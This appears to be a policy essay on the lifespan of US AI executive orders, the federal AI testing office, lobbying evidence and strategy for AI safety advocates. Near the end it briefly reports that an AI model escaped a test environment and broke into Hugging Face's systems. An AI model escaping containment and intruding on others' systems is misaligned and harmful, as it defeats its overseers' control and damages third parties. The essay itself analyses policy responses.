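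Thrower explains an order's lifespan partly by fixed features of the order and partly by political conditions that change from year to year. An order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed it. Her main results weaken when she leaves out a single 1986 document in which President Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders. Those orders made up about 23 percent of the revocations in her data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. So some revocations only clear out orders that were no longer in use, and some orders that haven't been revoked are probably inactive too.

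New presidents used to revoke few of their predecessors' orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017, each well under a tenth of what the predecessor had signed. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, so Thrower's data probably understate the risk that an order signed today will be revoked.

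### Whether agencies carry it out

An order can also fail while it is still in force. Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective*, looked for final regulations that cited an executive order as part of their legal authority. His data run from 1989 to 2011, and the underlying paper, *Do This! Do That! and Nothing Will Happen*, covers ten agencies.

| What the order does | Chance that an agency responds with a regulation |
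| --- | --- |
| Baseline | Just under 2.5% |
| Names the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Does both | Just over 67% |

The baseline looks worse than it is, since many orders only set up a committee or do something else that needs no regulation. The last row is more worrying, because no rule followed about a third of the time even when the president named an agency and asked it for a rule.

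Agencies responded less when their head's views were further from the president's and when more of their staff were political appointees. An agency's general ideology made no noticeable difference. Kennedy guesses, but didn't test, that agencies with more appointees lose competence. In a later study of 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, Kennedy and Rudalevige found that agencies were also more likely to respond when the instructions were specific and when they had the capacity to comply. An advisor who wants an order to work therefore has reason to care who runs the agency that receives it and whether that agency has enough qualified people.

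Kennedy's measure fits AI policy badly because much of that policy isn't made through regulations. The Commerce Department never finished its permanent rule on reporting by AI developers, so Kennedy would have counted that part of Biden's order as no response, even though companies did report. The voluntary framework that the June 2026 order asked for wouldn't count either. Officials finalized it in August, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

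### Two Biden policies that ended and one that survived

Biden's main AI order lasted just under 15 months, from 30 October 2023 until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The reporting requirement for developers ended with it. Companies had no reason to defend the requirement, and no agency had come to depend on the reports.

The chip rule of January 2025 was even shorter-lived. Biden's officials issued it in his last full week. It sorted countries into three groups: 18 close allies and partners that could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, those such as China that could buy almost none, and a large middle group that could buy limited numbers. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it and wouldn't enforce it. Trump arrived the same day in Saudi Arabia, which was in the middle group.

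Much the same White House staff had worked on the 2022 chip controls, using the same department and legal powers, and those controls were still partly in force in December 2026. The advisors' skill therefore can't explain why the 2022 controls outlasted the January 2025 rule. By then the 2022 controls had been in place for more than two years, companies had redesigned products around them, and many Republicans supported them because they were aimed at China. The January rule also restricted friendly countries, Nvidia opposed it, and nobody yet depended on it. Congress had exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, so Biden's staff could issue the rule quickly and Trump's staff could drop it just as quickly.

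The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced two days after Biden signed his order, was in a better position in January 2025. It had a staff of testers and its own funding, now $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Officials from several agencies worked with it through a task force on AI and national security.

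Trump's officials kept these things when they renamed the office in 2025, but they changed its purpose and renegotiated the agreements. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do.

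The agreements probably helped because they belonged to the office rather than to the people who negotiated them. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, just after Trump returned. The result came out 20 months later, when the office had been renamed twice and was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions that could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly.

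The office has also survived several short-lived directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of the office's parent agency, took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Testing appears to have depended less on any director than on the office's staff and agreements.

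Only part of the policy made by Biden's advisors has lasted. The government still tests AI models, but according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, the office has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the office more money. The office's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

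A statute would protect the office better, because without one a commerce secretary who dislikes the office can still close it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Why a short-lived policy can still matter

A short-lived policy can still have an effect if it is in force during the right months. Suppose developers keep releasing frontier models at the pace of spring 2026, about six every three months. A review program that lasted only as long as Biden's order would still cover about 30 releases. If testers caught one that could do serious damage, it would hardly matter that the next president ended the program. The 2022 chip controls may be a real example. Trump allowed sales of a much better chip to China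 in December 2025, but by then Chinese companies had been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally for more than three years.

Parts of a revoked policy can also appear elsewhere. California's 2025 law, for example, covers models above the same computing threshold as Biden's order, and Trump can't revoke that law. Whoever chose the threshold in 2023 may have had more lasting influence through a state legislature than through Biden.

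The argument about training staff is harder to assess. When Mythos appeared, the government already had people who knew how to test an unreleased model, because the institute had started hiring them two years earlier. But the June order let the NSA director decide which models count, so the White House evidently didn't think the Commerce testers were enough.

Short-lived policies can also do harm. The Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 chip rule two days before the compliance deadline, so companies that had spent money preparing for it lost that money, and those that had waited avoided the expense. After a few reversals like that, companies have good reason to delay complying with the next rule and lobby against it instead. A quick reversal can also make a technical measure partisan. Trump's officials dropped the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, and an advisor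 who wants similar work done now has to call it something else.

The critical-period argument works well for policies that take effect at once, such as stopping a shipment or testing a model that already exists, but it is much weaker for policies that need years of preparation, such as licensing or a new agency. For those, an advisor with perhaps two years in the job needs to find other people who will want to keep the policy.

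### Tracking each provision

Three Biden policies are too few to establish why some last. A better study would split each AI order into its instructions and trace each one to the present. Biden's 2023 order had about 150. Some are easy to trace, such as the instruction to appoint chief AI officers, which Trump's budget office kept.

Researchers would record whether an agency carried out each instruction, whether the instruction was still in force the day before Trump took office, and whether it is in force now. They would also record whether it had staff, money, a signed agreement or a regular user. If half of the 150 instructions had a regular user, a difference in survival rates of about 16 percentage points between the two halves would be enough to stand out from chance. That assumes each instruction survives or ends independently of the others, which isn't quite right, because Trump revoked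 them all at once. One-off tasks, such as writing a report, would need their own category.

The study would also need to identify who had fought for each provision. If provisions with a determined sponsor in the White House lasted no longer than the others, advisors would matter mostly while they were in office. If sponsored provisions lasted longer even after the sponsor left, that would be good evidence that an advisor's influence can continue after they leave. Researchers can already check the status of each provision in public documents, but most of the evidence about sponsors is in drafts that are not yet public.

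## Whom AI safety advocates should try to persuade

AI safety advocates can try to persuade the AI czar and other senior aides, agency staff, outsiders whom the president trusts, members of Congress, state legislators and the public. An organization with three or four policy staff can probably work seriously on only one or two of these audiences.

Senior aides can change the terms of an order within days, but the current ones may be gone in a year or two. Staff at an agency such as the Commerce Department's testing office often keep their jobs when the president changes. They decide which tests to run, but not whether developers must take part. A trusted outsider can reach the president directly, as David Sacks did by telephone in May 2026, but very few advocates know one. Congress can pass a law that the next president can't revoke, but it seldom passes anything on AI. States have done more,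 and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement on requiring developers to write and publish safety plans. Public opinion mostly affects what politicians think they can safely support.

The current czar, Jay Clayton, may be easier to approach than Sacks was. Trump said Clayton's task force would coordinate the government's dealings with public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That gives advocates a reason to ask for a meeting, but officials often consult people whose advice they don't intend to take.

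### What access is worth

Nobody has measured how much an hour spent talking to an AI czar changes policy. The closest evidence comes from lobbying, because lobbying firms have to report what their clients pay them.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) uses lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to follow lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. It compares the revenue of lobbyists whose former bosses retired, lost an election or died with that of lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed in office. In the sample, 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator in this way. When a senator left, the value of the contracts that a connected lobbyist worked on fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist.

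Lobbyists connected to a senator lost revenue within six months of the senator's departure, and their revenue was still 20 percent lower three years later. They hadn't become any less skilled, so the drop is a good estimate of what clients had been paying for the connection. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent, while those whose senators had sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations had no detectable loss. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call these connections "a perishable asset". An advocate's friendship with a chief of staff would probably also lose value when the chief of staff leaves. But the study measures what clients will pay for access, which may be more than the access is worth.

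Clients also seem to pay more for lobbyists' connections than for their expertise. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied about 37,000 lobbyists. It counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given money to the politician's campaign, and as an expert if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues. Including a lobbyist with a relevant connection raised the price of a job by 8 to 10 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for a relevant expert. The largest premium, more than 20 percent, was for teams made up entirely of people who had worked in the White House.

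Politicians seem somewhat more willing to deal with opponents who know the subject, which should interest AI safety advocates. Among lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of the experts came from the other party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-experts. However, this pattern also depends on which politicians the lobbyists chose to give money to.

The study closest to the White House covers the part of the Office of Management and Budget that reviews agencies' regulations, where officials will meet anyone who asks to discuss a rule. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) found that outside groups had lobbied the office on only 126 of 1,526 final rules it reviewed between 2005 and 2011. They used plagiarism software to compare the text an agency submitted with the text it published, and found that 18 percent changed on average. Each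 additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, or about 12 points for 20 groups.

Haeder and Yackee also found that rules changed more when only industry groups came to the meetings, by 2.3 points per meeting. They found no clear effect for meetings with only public interest groups. The estimate for those meetings was larger, at about 5 points per meeting, but very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1 to 11 points. So the data are compatible with public interest groups having as much effect per meeting as industry groups. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, Haeder and Yackee say that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases.

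The study can't show that lobbying caused the changes, since groups may lobby on rules that are about to change anyway. It also measures how much text changed rather than in whose favor. So far it has limited relevance to AI, because the government has written few AI regulations. If Congress creates an AI regulator, this office will probably review its rules, and advocates could ask for meetings as easily as companies can.

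Connections may matter much less at the agencies. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, examined about 2,000 comments that interest groups submitted on proposed regulations from 2000 to 2016. They expected groups that employed former officials to get more of their language into the final rules, but found no evidence that they did. One agency official described the most useful comments as detailed arguments with supporting evidence. Copied language is a crude measure of influence, but the result is encouraging for a group with good engineers and no contacts.

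### What advocates have tried

From 2022 to 2024, advocates invested mainly in people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, placed fellows with technology expertise in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks and paid their salaries. Its first funding, nearly $3 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI each had a Horizon fellow.

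Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress's attention to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected a licensing system to protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Other critics objected that few people in Congress knew who was paying.

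Horizon replied that it had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and was not an investment, and Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity. In a 2022 document that Politico also found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect any particular worldview. The criticism about disclosure seems the strongest. The charge that companies were buying legislation is weaker, partly because licensing would have burdened the same companies.

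The fellowships reached both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the program, reports that every fellow who finished it stayed in policy or public service. This is evidence that the program trains people who stay in government work, but not that they changed any policy.

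The clearest policy results came from an older group, the former staff of CSET. Open Philanthropy funded this Georgetown think tank almost entirely. Its former staff helped write the 2022 chip controls and the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow academics. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers rather than donors paid for his White House work. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to agencies in 2024 to complain about such arrangements. Buchanan says he followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff.

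When Biden's staff lost their jobs in January 2025, AI safety advocates lost most of their White House contacts. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock writes that Trump's officials spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Their attitude changed after the AI model Mythos. Advocates had warned about such models for years, but it seems to have taken an actual one to persuade the administration.

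In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models. Humans First, a conservative group, organized it. The signers had much better standing in this White House, but they got only June's voluntary order, which the letter may have helped to save.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Trump was unmoved in public, and Basu reports that in mid-September he called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

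Advocates have recently made more progress in Congress. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders demanding at least binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no preemption of stronger state laws. Congress looked like a poor prospect at the time. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

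By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Hashim and colleagues also report that Clayton's task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The coalition had asked for independent audits less than three months earlier, but the AI incidents over the summer are at least as likely to explain the task force's decision. The task force has no legal power of its own to punish a company that misses the deadline.

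Opponents of tougher AI regulation have spent heavily on elections. Basu reports that Sacks "blessed" a midterm operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favor such regulation. Trump's party lost the Senate anyway, but we can't infer much from that about how the money affected individual candidates or how nervous it made the winners.

### A worked comparison

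The expected value of trying to persuade someone depends on five things: the chance that a relevant decision comes up while they are in their job, the chance of being heard, the chance of changing the outcome once heard, the size of the change, and how long it lasts. Multiplying these gives a rough score.

Suppose an advocacy group can have one person spend a year persuading Clayton, the Commerce testing office or a congressional committee. The numbers below are illustrative guesses. Size is scored from 0 to 10, where 1 might be a better test for dangerous hacking abilities, 5 compulsory testing by executive order, and 8 a statute with binding standards and audits.

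| Input | AI czar | Agency testing office | Congressional committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision arises while the target is in post | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Advocate gets a real hearing | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Hearing changes the outcome | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Size of the change | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Years it lasts | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected value | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

For the czar, for example, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 × 2 = 0.16.

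Some of the guesses have a basis. An order signed in early 2027 would have about two years before the next president could revoke it. The testing office has survived one change of president, and agencies seem to consider good evidence even from groups without connections. For the committee, the decision is whether Congress passes any law on frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law by December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the guess of 10 percent doesn't look unreasonable.

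The testing office ranks first, but only narrowly. If the chance that Congress passes a law were 12 percent instead of 10 percent, the committee would tie with it, and at 20 percent the committee would score 0.48 and be clearly ahead. Nobody can estimate that chance to within two percentage points. The new bills are a reason to raise the estimate, but any that don't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

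The committee's lead, if it has one, also depends on the law being good. Bullock called the House draft of June 2026 the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it harmful overall. If there is a one in four chance that the group's work helps pass a law as harmful as a good law would be beneficial, the average size of the change falls from 8 to 4. The committee's score then falls to 0.12, which puts it last.

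The time horizon matters even more. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the next three years will probably be decisive for the technology. If only those years count, the testing office scores 0.22 and the czar still scores 0.16, but the committee falls to 0.07, even before allowing for the time a new regulator would need to hire staff and write rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to act anyway, because they don't expect stable policy from this White House. An advocate who expects dangerous models within two years should be more willing than Frazier and Rozenshtein are to work with current officials.

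The chance of being heard is probably the factor that varies most between advocates. A group that Clayton has never heard of may have about a 10 percent chance, while a lawyer who worked with him at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, might have a 50 percent chance. That would raise the czar's score to 0.80 and make him the best target for that lawyer by a wide margin. The best target therefore depends on the advocate. Former Republican staff and machine learning researchers, for example, should probably spend their time on different people.

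This calculation treats the three targets as separate, but they aren't. A well-designed test that the Commerce office adopts could later become the standard in a statute, which would make the test's value much higher than 0.29.

### What each view recommends

If individual advisors steer policy, advocates should mainly try to persuade people with access, ideally before they get it. A new czar or cyber director needs staff in the first few weeks and may accept names from anyone who seems competent and friendly. Training people for those jobs also makes sense, and the CSET alumni are the best argument for it. Once advisors are in office, advocates should bring them specific terms to put in a document, such as a deadline or a lead agency, because advisors have usually made a difference through such terms. Advocates should also raise proposals well before a crisis, since Jost and colleagues found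 that advisors' views had most of their effect in calmer periods.

If presidents make the decisions and choose advisors who agree with them, the AI czar mostly reflects Trump's opinions. The better targets now are people Trump listens to who already want more oversight, such as Bannon. A proposal also needs to serve something Trump wants, such as beating China or being able to claim he reined in the technology companies. The 2028 election is a larger opportunity under this view. Candidates will start forming opinions about AI in 2027, and the winner will hire people who share those opinions. Briefing the eventual winner well could achieve more than many meetings with current staff, but advocates would have to brief many candidates, since most of them will lose.

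If agencies, Congress and outside events determine AI policy, then personal relationships in the White House are nearly worthless, and advocates should work on things that are hard to undo. For the testing office, that means securing money, technical staff and a place in statute. Advocates should also help states pass and defend their own laws, because a developer that has to publish a safety plan in California has less reason to fight a similar federal rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft's three-year block on state laws was aimed at laws regulating how companies develop models. Part of the work in Washington is therefore protecting the laws states have already passed.

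These recommendations conflict more over money than over principle. A group could follow all three, but it would have only a third of its staff for each. Most advocates probably believe some mixture of the views, and if so, it seems sensible for them to spend more on whatever their staff are unusually good at.

### Relying on one patron

Having several contacts protects an advocate against a departure like that of Susie Wiles. If each contact has an even chance of still being in the job in two years, and they leave independently, an advocate with one contact has a 50 percent chance of still having one then, and an advocate with three has about an 88 percent chance of still having at least one. White House staff often don't leave independently, because a new chief of staff or a new president may replace several at once. One contact each in a congressional office, an agency and the White House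 is therefore safer than three in the White House.

Companies can be unreliable patrons too. Anthropic has long argued that being at the front of AI development gives it influence in Washington that it can use for safety. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. A company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer the ones that suit its business, so advocates who let a friendly developer write the text may get weaker rules than they want.

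### Partisan labels and backlash

Basu reports a fear inside AI labs that people will see warnings about catastrophic risk as opposition to Trump. Advocates can describe work on these risks as national security, but the testing office's work narrowed when its name changed.

Allies in both parties are probably better protection than changing the vocabulary. The September coalition included the conservative Institute for Family Studies as well as Public Citizen and Common Cause, and sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. But while Bannon's supporters and a progressive consumer group may both want compulsory testing, they disagree about almost everything else, and each may have to justify the alliance to its donors.

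The backlash against the fellowships is partly evidence that they worked, because journalists rarely investigate people with no influence. It would have been less damaging if fellows had named their funder in their biographies from the start and had not worked on bills that would affect the funder's investments. The limit on bills would have kept some well-qualified people off AI legislation in 2023, when Congress had few staff who understood the subject. Staying out of Washington to avoid criticism would have been worse, since the companies don't hesitate to seek influence there.

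### A text ready for the next incident

Several recent proposals moved quickly because someone had already written most of them. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the June draft came out, as the core of that draft. The testing provision in Trump's order resembled a proposal that Frazier and Dean Ball published after Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, had left the White House. That may be a coincidence, but officials trying to respond to Mythos within a few weeks had good reason to borrow a design that looked finished.

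Incidents speed up policymaking further. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to The Framework (2026). The bill hasn't become law.

Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that if nobody has a careful text ready after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, the White House will improvise under great political pressure and overreach. That could hurt advocates even if a harsh rule looked like success, because a badly designed rule is easier for a court to strike down or for the next president to revoke, and it would give opponents an example to use for years.

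The opponents also have drafts ready. Anthropic's draft bill was already circulating in October, and supporters of preemption have had versions of their proposal ready since 2025. A member of Congress who needs a bill the week after an incident may adopt the first plausible one.

Advocates should draft each proposal in more than one form, because they can't know in advance who will be able to act. To make incident reporting compulsory, for example, a group could write a clause for an executive order, an amendment to the Commerce office's agreements with developers, and a section of a statute. Clayton could take the first to Trump. The second would need only the office and the companies, and the third would need Congress. Writing all three might take a lawyer and an engineer a couple of months. That is much less time than a year spent trying to get to know one chief of staff, and the group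 will still have the drafts when the chief of staff leaves.
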